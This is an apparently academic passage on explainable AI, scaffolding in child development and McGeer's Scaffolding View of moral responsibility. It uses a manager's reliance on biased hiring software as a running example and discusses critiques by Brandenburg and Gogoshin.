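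Hulstijn (2026), in *Roles and Relationships*, analyses explainer and explainee as roles in a script. A role comes with expertise, responsibilities, norms and powers, and only a qualified agent can play it. The responsibilities are role responsibilities in Hart's sense. For example, a surgeon who explains an operation must know about it and must not hide its risks, and she may decide where to begin. The patient may interrupt, ask for plainer words or say that he isn't convinced.

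In the sXAI account, the explainer's main duty is to adapt to the explainee's current understanding, which requires finding out what it is. The explainee's main duty is to help the explainer do this by showing what she has and hasn't understood. The terms C, M and G are useful for deciding who has failed when an explanation doesn't work.

Suppose the job-seeker asks the same question twice and the system repeats its first answer. She has clearly signalled that she doesn't understand, so the failure is the explainer's. If she says that she understands when she doesn't, M is wrong because of her. Whether she deserves blame is less clear. Explainees feel pressure to show that they have understood, and admitting for the third time that they haven't can be embarrassing. The pressure may be weaker with a machine, since Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned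 with a robot than with a human teacher.

She may also sincerely but wrongly think she has understood. She then can't signal that she hasn't, and her ignorance excuses her unless she was careless. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) describes a similar difficulty with educational software that lets pupils choose among several kinds of help. Pupils who don't know how to organise an investigation can hardly know which help to choose, so "they need scaffolds for the scaffolds". An AI system that explains more only on request likewise requires users to know what help they need, including those least able to tell. This is a good reason to place the duty of checking understanding mainly on the explainer, who usually knows more about the subject.

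The goal can be wrong as well. If Herbert's company sets up its hiring software to get managers to accept recommendations quickly, the explanations may suit Herbert very well and still give him no way to test a recommendation. He could do everything an explainee should do and be no better able to answer April, and the fault would lie with whoever chose the goal. But if the system offers Herbert useful reasons and he closes the window without reading them, he is in the same position as John, who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet.

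For now, "the system should check" can mean that its designers should make it check, since it may seem odd to say that a machine has duties. Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026), in *Responsibilities in sXAI*, expect people to consider adaptive systems as partners, but people can consider a system a partner even if it owes them nothing.

### Tutoring in the zone of proximal development

Children take part in explanations long before they can give one. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that abilities first appear in activities a child carries out with others, and that she later becomes able to use them alone. He used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what she can do alone and what she can do with guidance from an adult or help from more able peers. Two children who do equally well alone may have different zones, because one gets much further with help. Vygotsky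 thought that a teacher should pay more attention to what a child can do with help than to what she can already do alone.

Vygotsky never used the term "scaffolding", according to *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998), although people often credit him with the idea. The first extended treatment of it seems to be *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which did not refer to him. Wood, Bruner and Ross observed a tutor helping thirty children aged three to five to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. She worked with one child at a time and tried to let each do as much as possible alone.

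The differences between the ages were large. *child psychology topic 4*, a set of student revision notes, gives the following figures for how many of the correct constructions the children made without help and how often they succeeded after the tutor showed or told them what to do.

| Age | Constructions made without help | Success after showing | Success after telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 18% |
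| 4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 | More than 75% | 80% | 57% |

The three-year-olds usually rejected the tutor's suggestions, especially the spoken ones, while the older children hardly ever did. Showing worked better than telling at every age. The tutor chose when to show and when to tell, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it suggests that the youngest children got little out of spoken explanations.

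Wood, Bruner and Ross distinguished six things that a tutor does:

- recruitment, or getting the child interested in the task
- reducing the degrees of freedom, or simplifying the task so that there is less to get right at once
- maintaining direction, or keeping the child working towards the goal
- marking critical features, or drawing attention to what matters
- controlling frustration
- demonstrating an idealised version of the solution

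Much of this has little to do with conveying information. A hiring system that lists the factors that counted most against April at best marks some critical features. It doesn't keep Herbert interested when he has sixty more files to get through, or stop him from giving up when the list makes no sense to him.

The three psychologists also held that "comprehension of the solution must precede production". A child who doesn't know what a finished pyramid looks like can't use a hint about the next block. Similarly, Herbert needs some idea of what a fair assessment of April would look like before an explanation of the software's ranking can help him produce one. If he has no such idea at all, a good explainer can't make up for that, at least not in a few sentences on a screen.

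### From filling a slot to running the game

At about the same time, Jerome Bruner, one of the three, was studying how babies learn to talk. Pea, then a doctoral student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory, recalls that the group explained this partly through what Bruner called formats. A format is a regularly structured situation in which only a few meanings are possible. In peekaboo, for example, the mother hides, reappears and says "boo", always in that order, so a baby who knows no words can still work out what comes next and when to take her turn.

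Hodapp, Goldfield and Boyatzis (1984), whose study Stone reviews, filmed 17 mothers playing games like this with their babies every month while the babies were 8 to 16 months old. When a game was new, the mothers helped a lot, for example by holding out their hands to show they were ready to catch a ball. As the babies mastered the game, the mothers helped less. In the early months, the babies were more likely to roll the ball when their mothers held out their hands. They also showed certain skills, such as finding their mother when she hid, at least a month earlier in the games than in less interactive settings. They may have learned the skills in the games and then used them elsewhere. But the study had no comparison group, and a new skill might appear first wherever it is easiest to use, even if the games did nothing to produce it.

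Later researchers speak of pragmatic frames, which are recurring sequences in which a child at first fills one slot and later takes over more. When looking at picture books, for example, a parent often points to a picture, asks what it is, names it and confirms the name. At first, the child may only look or babble on her turn. Later she supplies the name, and eventually she does the pointing and asks the questions. *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) groups pragmatic frames with the jobs of explaining, as structures larger than a few turns of talk and smaller than a whole type of dialogue. If the jobs are also slots in a frame, then a child who asks "why?" has taken on the job of saying what needs explaining and left the rest to the adult. Over the years, she could take over the other jobs until she can run the whole explanation for someone else. Some philosophers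 think praise and blame build up the capacities for responsibility in a similar way.

Children seem to start seeking help very early. In the 2002 lecture *The Why?*, Wood observes that babies of about eight to ten months begin to look back and forth between objects and people. When something is out of reach, they stretch towards it and look at whoever is nearby. Helping follows soon after. In a study by Ken Kaye, toddlers between 18 months and 2 years who had learned to get a cookie out of a transparent tube spontaneously helped another toddler who couldn't.

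In Wood's best example, two six-year-olds had to decide whether they had enough money for an 18-pence eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded that they didn't. Without being asked to teach him, the girl picked up the coin, told him it was ten, and counted on slowly through the pennies. Then he took his turn and got it right. The next day he managed a variety of similar tasks alone.

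She noticed his mistake, drew his attention to the one thing he had overlooked, and then held back to see whether he could carry on. Wood thinks holding back is a fundamental difficulty in teaching, because people feel a strong urge to take over when they see someone struggling with a task they can do themselves. He acknowledges that the girl wasn't typical. He and his colleagues had deliberately chosen children who were on the verge of making this discovery, and some of the partners who knew how to do the task seemed incapable of helping. In *On Becoming a Tutor*, Wood, Wood and colleagues studied the ability to help more systematically, with 16 pairs of children at each of the ages three, five and seven. A computer taught one child in each pair to assemble a construction, and that child then taught the other. Wood reports that some children as young as three could take the other child's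 perspective and fit their help to it.

Knowing how to do something is evidently different from being able to explain it, even in very simple tasks. An AI system that ranks applicants very well might therefore explain its rankings badly, and a separate explainer with access to the system might do better.

### Does the help have to end?

Builders take scaffolding down when a wall can stand by itself, but they need the same scaffolding again for the next house. Stone points out that the psychologists' version differs in this respect, because a child who has had good help building one pyramid should need less with the next. The tutor was supporting her understanding of how to build pyramids as well as her work on that one.

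Pea makes the gradual withdrawal of help, which he calls fading, part of the definition of scaffolding. The tutor keeps checking the help she gives against what the learner can do, and reduces it as the learner improves. If the support never fades, Pea would call it distributed intelligence, where a person achieves something together with her tools and helpers and there may be no point in asking what she could do alone. He was struck that none of the articles he was reviewing about software for teaching science reported evidence of fading. He worried that pupils who used the software might resemble Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. In one of those articles, Sherin, Reiser and Edelson denied that scaffolding has to fade.

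The dispute is partly about a word, and Pea doesn't object to distributed intelligence. Nobody expects airline passengers to learn to cross mountains without a plane, or scientists to model the climate without a computer. He even calls fading a "somewhat Puritanical" idea. In his view, people have to weigh the risk of losing a tool against the effort of learning to manage without it.

An explanation that accompanies every recommendation indefinitely isn't scaffolding by Pea's definition, but it may still be enough for responsibility. There is no obvious reason why a process that includes a tool could not pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. If an explanation helps Herbert see and weigh the reasons for and against April, he is no less responsible than a short-sighted manager who reads her file with glasses.

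The difference between scaffolding and permanent support matters when the support is faulty. A manager who has learned from many explanations what a biased ranking looks like has some chance of spotting one that the software presents as fair, while a manager who has only repeated the explanations has very little chance. Both can give April equally fluent answers while the software works well, so it would be hard to tell them apart without taking the explanations away for a while and seeing how they judge. Whether regular use of AI advice also erodes skills people already had is a separate empirical question.

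### Does tailored help work better?

The sXAI account gives the explainer a duty to adapt. The main justification for such a duty is that people understand more when help is tailored to them. For a long time, the best-known evidence for this was a small 1978 experiment in which David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton had an adult teach 32 three-year-olds to build a block tower, with eight children in each of four groups. One group received contingent instruction, in which the tutor gave less explicit help with the next piece after a success and more explicit help after a failure. The other groups received demonstrations, spoken instructions, or help that alternated between the most and least explicit kinds regardless of how the child was doing. Afterwards, the children taught contingently did significantly better by themselves. Stone calls the results ambiguous because nobody had tested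 what the children could do beforehand.

Stone also describes two later experiments with favourable results. Pacifici and Bearison (1991) did test children beforehand. Twenty three-year-olds whose tutor adjusted her prompts systematically made more progress on puzzles than nine whose mothers helped as they saw fit. But the tutor presumably differed from the mothers in other ways. Day and Cordon (1993) compared two groups of 32 third-graders who were learning how a balance scale works. The group with adjusted help learned faster and retained more. This is better evidence because the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the children's impulsivity, independence and verbal intelligence.

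Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate the original result. Their preregistered study, *What it takes to tutor*, randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of instruction. The tutors followed the instructions about as accurately as the original tutor had, 68.9% of the time compared with 70%, but contingent instruction made no difference to how well the children then did on their own. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* points out that the other three groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978, and only the original contingent group stood out. The eight children in that group had attempted the task far more often than the children in the new study, so they may have been unusually keen.

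In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit stresses that the result doesn't mean scaffolding never works, and says that much depends on timing and dosing. That is reasonable, since the experiment tested one rule on one puzzle at one age, and Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost concentration. Wood had reached a similar view long before the replication. Hendrick quotes him as saying he used to think it relatively straightforward to decide when to intervene, "but not anymore". However, this defence raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to build an AI explainer, because a rule about successes and failures is easy to program, but good timing is much harder to program if experienced tutors can't say what it consists of.

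Evidence from classrooms is mixed. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, studied 30 Dutch teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 who worked in small groups on a project about the European Union. Seventeen of the teachers had taken a programme on scaffolding. When groups worked alone for long periods, closely tailored help improved achievement more than loosely tailored help, once the researchers had allowed for pupils' effort. When teachers helped often, loosely tailored help was better for both achievement and effort. Pupils appreciated closely tailored help more.

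An AI explainer that is always available and adapts to every question is more like the teachers who helped often, and close tailoring did worse in those teachers' groups. A classroom is very different from Herbert's office, so this is only a reason for caution. But the study gives designers a reason not to rely on how much users say they like an explanation. An explainer should still notice when someone is lost, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that people will understand more if a system adjusts its help after every answer.

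### People and a chatbot

Researchers can use conversational AI to observe these roles between a person and a machine. Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, filmed 77 people in 29 sessions in 2023. One side of the screen showed Artemis, a simulation in which cartoon cats learn over many generations to dodge falling hotdogs. Users could change its settings with sliders, some with obscure labels such as "Top K". The other side showed Pythia, a chatbot running on GPT-4 with access to information about the simulation, including its source code. Participants had 10 to 20 minutes to find out how it all worked.

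Pythia could answer questions its designers hadn't foreseen and ask questions of its own, but much depended on what participants thought it was. One married couple treated the simulation as a contest between hotdogs and cats, and the wife wondered which side the AI was on. When her husband asked Pythia which it wanted to win, it answered that it had no preferences and that the aim was to observe how AI-controlled cats get better at avoiding hotdogs. She read out the part about the cats and concluded that the AI plays for the cats. Pythia had addressed the misunderstanding directly, but the couple didn't reply, so it had no way to detect that they had taken its answer to mean it was on the cats' side.

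Another pair believed that the reset button locked in their slider values, but it restored the defaults. They built a careful routine around this belief and followed it consistently. In several sessions, people thought they were training the cats by moving the mouse or pressing the arrow keys. These participants were reasoning from evidence, some quite methodically, but they didn't know they had anything to ask about.

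A third pair did better. When Pythia ended an answer by asking whether they understood the role of mutation in genetic algorithms, they laughed, admitted to each other that they weren't sure, and typed that they understood to some extent and would like it to elaborate. The explainer checked their understanding and the explainees answered honestly, as the sXAI account requires.

Klowait and colleagues conclude that an AI functions as an explainer only when people engage with it as a partner in constructing the explanation. They analysed three excerpts in detail and did not measure how much anyone had learned, so the study doesn't show how often the roles break down or whether Pythia helped overall. Some of the difficulties came from the set-up. Pythia never spoke first and typically took 10 to 30 seconds to answer, and people's attention wandered back to the cats while they waited. A designer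 could shorten the delay, let Pythia speak first, and give it access to users' actions so that it could step in when they press reset for the wrong reason.

On Hulstijn's account, an agent must qualify for a role to play it. The married couple's session suggests that the other person must also recognise the role and take up her own. So a company that puts a chatbot next to its hiring software has not yet explained anything to Herbert. If he never thinks to ask the chatbot why the software rejected April, he won't learn why, and he may not realise there was anything to ask.

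## How holding people responsible helps to make them responsible

In the games that developmental psychologists filmed, mothers held out their hands for a ball that their babies had only begun to roll. Treating the babies as players may have helped them become players. McGeer thinks resentment, gratitude and forgiveness do something similar for adults. In what she calls the Scaffolding View, people who hold one another responsible help one another acquire and keep the abilities that responsibility requires. April's anger at Herbert expresses a judgment of how he treated her, but if McGeer is right, it can also make him a better judge of the next applicant.

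### Two readings of Strawson and a test for both

Strawson thought philosophers could learn what makes someone a responsible agent by studying how people hold one another responsible. McGeer asks why this method should work, starting with the two readings of Strawson that she compares to fashion and to the colour red.

She calls the fashion reading the Conventionalist View. On this view, a community's norms determine who is responsible, so one person can be wrong about it but the whole community can't. On the colour reading, which she calls the Indicative View, everyone could be wrong about some cases, and people could discover the mistake and revise their norms.

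McGeer judges both views by whether they can make sense of desert. Strawson wrote his lecture to settle a dispute between "optimists", who defended praise and blame as ways of regulating behaviour, and "pessimists", who objected that wrongdoers deserve blame whether or not blaming them does any good. The pessimists also thought that nobody could deserve blame without a special power to originate their own actions. Strawson hoped to keep desert without the special power, and McGeer thinks any theory in Strawson's tradition has to do the same.

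The Conventionalist View has trouble explaining how a court could be wrong about who can be held responsible. In the sixteenth century, the French lawyer Barthélemy Chassenée defended the rats of Autun against a criminal charge of stealing grain. He won without ever arguing that a rat is not the kind of creature one can accuse. Most people today would say the court was wrong about rats, but a Conventionalist can say only that its norms were different from ours. A stubborn Conventionalist will reply that our certainty about rats only shows how thoroughly we have absorbed our own norms. McGeer admits that she can't refute this without assuming what the Conventionalist denies, but she thinks anyone who accepts desert as a test at all already leans towards the other view.

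The Indicative View looks more promising. R. Jay Wallace, one of its defenders, argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible if she can grasp moral reasons and use them to control her behaviour. McGeer's objection concerns what it means to have such an ability. The most explicit answer is that an ability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile if its structure would make it shatter in a wide range of circumstances, and a person is reasons-responsive if her makeup would lead her to respond to reasons in a wide range of circumstances. She can have this ability and still occasionally fail to respond, just as a fragile glass occasionally survives a fall.

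Suppose the prejudiced Herbert was able to see that April's race was no reason to reject her, and that nothing stopped him from acting on this. Why didn't he? When a fragile glass hits a hard floor and stays whole, we put it down to chance. If chance also explains Herbert's failure, he seems unlucky rather than blameworthy. Perhaps he was lazy and didn't bother to think. But could he have overcome his laziness? If he couldn't, we are blaming him for something he could do nothing about. If he could, we still need to know why he didn't, and the explanation is again either chance or the special power Strawson wanted to avoid. McGeer and Philip Pettit call this the hard problem of responsibility.

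The argument works best against someone who rests blame entirely on the unused ability. It works less well against Shoemaker, who can point to Herbert's contempt for April, which explains why Herbert failed her and makes anger fitting. McGeer thinks the most plausible theories that start from the quality of a person's will are really theories of reasons-responsiveness, but she leaves the argument for that to another paper.

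### An ability that needs practice

McGeer proposes that the ability to respond to reasons is a skill. She takes the idea from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which distinguishes skills such as chess, mountaineering and target-shooting from habits. Each performance of a habit repeats the one before, but a skilled person adjusts what she does based on earlier attempts and so, in Ryle's words, "is still learning."

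A theory of dispositions can allow that people become more or less reasons-responsive, just as a glass can become more or less fragile. According to McGeer, however, it leaves out how skills change. People build skills by trying things and attending to the results, and lose them through neglect, whereas glass stays fragile unless somebody strengthens it. An adult may find that she has almost lost a language she spoke well as a child. She stays fluent in her first language only because she practises it all day, though she doesn't think of this as practice.

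Skills also differ in the feedback they need. Someone learning to shoot can see where the shots land, so a teacher is helpful but not strictly necessary. Nobody can learn a language that way, because speaking correctly means following norms that the speakers share, interpret and gradually change. McGeer thinks the ability to respond to moral reasons is like language in this respect. Moral reasons largely concern how people should treat and regard one another, and people work that out together as circumstances change. Herbert may have been trained very well in fair interviewing before anyone had thought about what a manager should do with a ranking he can't inspect, so he will learn the answer partly from people who object to what he does.

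The comparison with language suits some moral reasons better than others. People need one another to settle what counts as a fair interview, but they may not need one another to notice that a burn hurts. McGeer's argument can hold even if some moral reasons aren't like grammar. It is enough if a person who never heard an objection would gradually get worse at seeing what others could reasonably object to, which seems likely.

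### Blame that expects an answer

McGeer describes the reactive attitudes as proleptic, meaning that they help bring about what they presuppose. Bernard Williams had used the word this way about blame. The idea sounds paradoxical, since if Herbert lacks the ability, blaming him for not using it looks unfair, and if he already has it, blame can't bring it about. The paradox weakens if we think of the ability as a skill. A tennis coach who tells a beginner to watch the ball treats her as able to do it. The beginner has enough skill to use the advice, and using it will make her more skilled.

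Many followers of Strawson agree that resentment expresses a demand. McGeer adds that people who address a demand to someone expect a reply. They want an explanation or a justification and, if there isn't one, an admission and a commitment to do better.

Suppose April confronts the prejudiced Herbert, and the conversation goes as well as it could. In expressing her resentment, she tells him that he owed her more regard. He has no excuse, and he comes to see that he was insensitive to reasons for treating her differently. Conceding the point would not be enough, because in blaming him she also calls on him to regret what he did and to take responsibility for doing better. His remorse shows her that he has understood the complaint and makes it reasonable for her to expect more of him in future. She therefore stops resenting him and forgives him, which makes him more confident that he can do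 better. By the end, he can respond to reasons that he missed before.

McGeer notes that this sequence is ideal chiefly from the blamer's point of view, since it vindicates her complaint. But the blamed person may think the complaint is mistaken. Suppose April is just as angry with the Herbert who relied on accredited software, and he is indignant because he followed the procedure and had no way of knowing about the bias. By showing his indignation, he tells April that she has misjudged him and asks her to change her mind. They now disagree about which reasons should have guided him, so at least one of them has something to learn. Both will have learned something if they conclude, as they might, that he could not have detected the bias but should have read her file before rejecting her. For McGeer, this exchange also succeeds if it ends in a shared understanding of what the reasons were,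 who missed them and why, and what they owe each other from now on.

McGeer therefore holds that a responsible agent need only be susceptible to the scaffolding power of reactive attitudes, "experienced as a form of moral address". The Indicative View requires that Herbert was able to respond to the relevant reasons when he rejected April, whereas McGeer requires only that he can become sensitive to such reasons, partly because other people take him to task afterwards. She expects ordinary human emotions to explain much of this susceptibility but doesn't work out the psychology. Whether anything without such emotions could have it is a separate question.

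People also blame those who will never respond, as Talbert pointed out against Shoemaker. McGeer replies that a man who shrugs off every rebuke is still a proper target, because he only has to be capable of responding. She would exempt him only on good evidence of a psychological, and ultimately neurological, disorder. The dead can't respond at all, so for them she appeals to other functions that blame has acquired. Blaming a dead man signals that he was able to do better and that the blamer is ready to defend the norm he broke, and bystanders can learn from hearing it. This explains why such blame is useful, but it is less convincing as an account of what a woman feels when she resents her dead father, which may have nothing to do with bystanders.

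### What a wrongdoer deserves

It is natural to tell someone who has behaved badly, "You could have done otherwise." Philosophers have usually taken this as a claim about the moment of action and argued about what would make it true. McGeer observes that people usually say it heatedly, to someone from whom they expect more, and rarely as a detached report of an abstract possibility. She thinks it means roughly "you have what it takes". On her view, it is true if the person has the skill to any degree, and saying it helps them develop the skill further.

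McGeer reinterprets desert in the same spirit. She asks whether a person with this kind of skill deserves to have others exhort her to do better and give her the feedback she needs, whereas the pessimists asked how a particular act came about and whether the agent had other options. McGeer thinks the person does, because withholding this help would fail to respect her as a person. Defenders of retribution often claim that giving wrongdoers what they deserve respects them as persons. McGeer also connects desert with respect, but she rejects retribution and thinks her account removes any rationale for it.

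McGeer can answer much of the complaint that Strawson's pessimists made about the optimists, that they turn blame into a tool for improving people. On her account, blame works by getting someone to see a reason. The company could also stop Herbert from discriminating by docking his pay, but he might not learn anything from that about what he owed April. Herbert can also argue back against blame, and the person who blamed him may turn out to be the one who has to change, neither of which is true when others merely manage or train someone.

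But April thinks Herbert deserves her anger because of what he did to her. She isn't asking whether he deserves a chance to improve. Suppose that before she speaks to him, he sees that he deserves her anger, is deeply sorry, and has changed how he works. He would then have little to learn from her anger, yet most people would say that she is still entitled to it. McGeer could reply that skills need upkeep and that April's anger confirms what Herbert has worked out. That gives April a reason to express her anger, but it doesn't explain why he deserves it.

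If the aim is improvement, it is also unclear why we should blame the person who caused the harm rather than others who may need improving more. *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, a commentary that draws on McGeer, sensibly answers that something has probably gone wrong in the agency of a person who was involved in a harm, even if nobody could reasonably have expected her to avoid it. But this reason also applies to the Herbert who trusted accredited software, whom most people would excuse.

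McGeer explains why a practice of mutual blame is worth having and how it differs from manipulation. She is less successful in showing that a particular wrongdoer deserves a particular person's anger. The hard problem she raised for the Indicative View remains, because Herbert could still say that only chance made him fail this time. She concedes that her notion of desert is less austere than the pessimists' but thinks it is substantial enough.

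Experiments have not settled which notion ordinary people hold. McGeer cites studies concluding that people want wrongdoers to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. She also cites Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), which found that punishment is satisfying if the offender responds to the message it was meant to convey. That finding fits her claim that people who blame someone want an answer, but it doesn't show that an answer is all they want when they are angry.

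### Reproaching people who don't deserve blame

*Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger* (Brandenburg 2019) compares McGeer's theory with similar ones by Manuel Vargas and Michael McKenna. Vargas holds that blame draws a person's attention to what others see as morally important. Like McGeer, he justifies blame by its tendency to make people better at governing themselves. He also thinks that the ability to respond to reasons depends on circumstances more than most theorists admit, so a manager might have it at ten in the morning and lack it at the end of the day with sixty files left. McKenna treats blame as a reply in a moral conversation. He thinks that if a person showed ill will and can understand the reply, its fittingness is itself a justification, whether or not it improves anyone.

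All three theorists concentrate on people who are competent enough to deserve blame. By the usual standard, such a person can already recognise the reasons she ignored, and act on them, in a range of similar circumstances, without further development, training or therapy. Yet parents get angry with small children, and staff in psychiatric wards sometimes reproach patients they think could not have done better. Strawson's followers tend to regard such anger as a mistake or a pretence, but Brandenburg thinks it can be perfectly appropriate.

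She defines reproach as an emotional response to someone's breaking a norm, which challenges the person and calls for a reaction. A frown or a raised eyebrow may be enough. Disdain is different, because one can disdain a person without addressing him. Blame is a kind of reproach that also charges the person with showing ill will or disregard when he was already able to do better. So one can tell someone "that was unfair to her" without implying "and you knew better".

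Her main example comes from a television documentary by Louis Theroux about people with severe brain damage. Theroux is talking to the mother of a man called Earl when Earl bursts in and abuses her. She starts to cry and says this happens all the time. Theroux asks Earl whether he has just lost a game of FIFA, a football video game, and Earl says he has. Theroux suggests that he is taking it out on his mother and ought to apologise. "Why?" says Earl. "She doesn't care." Theroux looks pointedly at the mother, who is still crying. Earl looks too, then walks over, apologises and gives her a big hug.

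Brandenburg thinks that Earl's injury probably prevents him from noticing his mother's distress at such moments, or from controlling the impulse to take his temper out on her. He says that she doesn't care while she is in tears in front of him, which suggests that Brandenburg is right. If so, Earl doesn't deserve blame. But Theroux's reproach brought her distress to his attention, and he responded to it as a reason. The reproach enabled him to do in that moment what he could not have done by himself. Brandenburg doubts that it gave him a lasting ability to notice such things.

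In Brandenburg's other example, a four-year-old on a train with his father is so excited by what he sees that he shouts about it and shoves his father's shoulder. His annoyed father tells him to quieten down and look around, because other people are working or reading and he is bothering them. The boy steals a few glances at the passengers and whispers for the next fifteen minutes, but gets louder again as the train approaches a big station. He is probably too young to grasp by himself why noise matters on a train, or to restrain himself when he is excited, so he doesn't deserve blame either. But she thinks that such feedback gradually develops a responsiveness that he will eventually have without his father. Infants seem inclined to soothe someone in pain without being taught, but children need much more help to learn that they should be quiet on a train.

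At first the two cases look much alike, because each reproach works for a while and the boy, like Earl, soon needs another. It takes years to see whether a reproach has developed an ability or merely enabled a response. Pea made the same distinction between help that fades and help that has to stay. If a colleague asks "Did you open her file?" whenever Herbert is about to reject someone, the question enables him to respond to what is in the file. It has developed an ability only if he comes to open the files even when the colleague is on holiday.

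Neither example proves much about how often reproach works. Brandenburg made up the train journey, and she acknowledges that Earl may have apologised because he wanted Theroux to like him or felt threatened by him. It is also unclear which part of Theroux's behaviour prompted the apology. He showed some disapproval, but he also drew Earl's attention to a crying woman, and a friendly "Look at your mum" might have worked as well.

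### Where reproach ends and blame begins

Brandenburg proposes that a person is an appropriate target of reproach if reproach can make him more aware of a moral reason and may motivate him to act on it, now or in the future. Such a person is responsible in the limited sense that others may call him out on what he did and ask him to do better. On this view, Strawson's plea "He's only a child" would exempt a child from blame, but others could still speak to him about what he did.

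This fills a gap in the other theories. McKenna says that moral address can't reach people who are exempt from responsibility. Earl doesn't deserve blame, but moral address can reach him, so McKenna's theory has no clear place for him. Vargas says that adults are generally feigning when they hold young children responsible. The father on the train isn't feigning his annoyance, however, and Brandenburg suspects that Vargas means only that parents don't really think their children are blameworthy.

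McGeer has the opposite difficulty. She requires only that a responsible agent be susceptible to reproach. Earl and the boy both are, so she seems committed to saying that they deserve blame just as Herbert does. She could reply that the skill comes in degrees and that blame should too, but she would still need to distinguish telling someone "you can learn to do this" from telling him "you could already do it". Brandenburg adds that philosophers who want to abolish blame usually object to the harshness of resentment and indignation. If mild reproach cultivates people's abilities just as well, McGeer has given them no reason to accept the harsher emotions.

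The line is hard to draw in practice because it depends on how wide a range of similar circumstances a person must be able to cope with, which Brandenburg admits is often unclear. Competent adults can also fall below it. She imagines a married woman in the 1960s who angrily confronts her husband with injustices that he doesn't realise he is committing. If the society he grew up in left him unable to see them, he may not deserve blame, but he can understand what her anger conveys and start to see them now.

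The Herbert who trusted accredited software is in a similar position. Even if he isn't to blame for discriminating against April, she can fittingly reproach him, and her complaint may be his first sign that something is wrong with the rankings. Once he has heard it, he can't claim the same ignorance about the next applicant.

### Doing the right thing to avoid blame

One worry about McGeer's view is that a person who is sensitive to blame will do the right thing for the wrong reason. In *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, Gogoshin (2023) grants that McGeer has a sophisticated answer but argues that it fails. Gogoshin argues that McGeer redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit whatever praising and blaming produce, and overlooks a fragile but "genuine" sensitivity that people also have. Gogoshin's dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, describes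 the genuine kind as a direct sensitivity to what makes an act right, without reference to how any audience will react.

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes how blame can change people's behaviour without making them more responsible. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a penalty, without thinking about the people he might hurt. Someone may develop an aversion to a kind of act without learning what is wrong with it, or come to care more about avoiding censure than about avoiding harm. After April's complaint, Herbert might start accepting more Black women only because complaints are unpleasant. He might feel uneasy whenever he rejects one, but never consider whether he has treated her fairly. He might even put his energy into keeping his record clean. April would struggle to tell any of this from a change of heart, because he could apologise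 and change his behaviour in every case.

Gogoshin also objects that McGeer relies on idealised exchanges. For blame to teach the right lesson, the person who blames must have sound moral views and the standing to complain, and must express the right amount of blame in the right way. The person blamed must be disposed to take it well. Even then, blame may fail. When the audience has bad values, feedback makes people worse. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) examines this in street gangs and in online communities of incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners and are often hostile to women. A member of such a group may be very sensitive to what the others think of him. Sometimes doing the right thing means resisting blame, as Herbert would have to if his colleagues complained that he was holding everyone up by questioning the software.

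McGeer has a reply to this criticism, because she requires more than susceptibility to social pressure. The person must experience the other's reaction as moral address and be capable of becoming sensitive to the reasons behind it. Someone who hears April's anger only as a threat to his career doesn't experience it as moral address. McGeer's account also makes room for people who argue back. Someone who only wanted the blame to stop would be more likely to apologize, since that is usually quicker. And the motive that starts a person learning can change. The boy on the train may at first lower his voice only because his father is cross, and years later do it because someone is reading.

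Gogoshin agrees that responsible agency consists in susceptibility to our practices, and that people need some sensitivity to others' reactions to respond to the full range of moral considerations. But she denies that this sensitivity is sufficient for what she calls moral autonomy, and would rather admit a gap between responsible agency and genuine sensitivity than define the terms so that it disappears.

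She is right that susceptibility to social pressure isn't the same as sensitivity to moral reasons. McGeer's whole reply depends on the words "experienced as a form of moral address", but McGeer says little about how that experience differs from plain discomfort at someone's displeasure. Still, the objection shows only that blame can produce conformity without understanding, which McGeer can accept. How often it does so is an empirical question. The most revealing evidence would be how people behave when nobody will find out, or when everyone around them disapproves of the right choice.

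### Rebukes that come with reasons

The father on the train gave his son a reason along with the rebuke. The case favours McGeer's view if children take in the reasons, and Gogoshin's if they take in only the tone of voice.

Brandenburg draws on research in developmental psychology that gives McGeer some support. Parents usually respond to very young children's misbehaviour with plain feeling and commands, and add explanations once the child can follow them. Older children already know the standard, so a reproachful look may be enough. The explanations fade, as a tutor's help should. Constant reproach isn't very helpful, and researchers recommend varying the response to suit the child, the situation and what the child did. Several of the studies and reviews that Brandenburg cites suggest that emotion and reasons work together. A parent's evident feeling helps motivate the child to act on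 the reason, and shows how much the standard matters to the parent.

This makes it plausible that a rebuke with a reason changes children's conduct, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the reason. Brandenburg also says that mothers who tend to respond reproachfully to antisocial acts foster moral development, citing Grusec, Dix and Mills (1982). Judging by its title, that paper studies the reverse relation, how children's transgressions affect mothers' discipline. Parents may also explain more to children who are easy to reason with, so if explanations and good behaviour are linked, either could cause the other. A stronger test would compare the same rebuke with and without a reason, observing the children after the adult had left the room. Age would also matter, because the three-year-olds who built pyramids with a tutor usually rejected her spoken suggestions, and children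 that young may notice that an adult is cross but miss the explanation.

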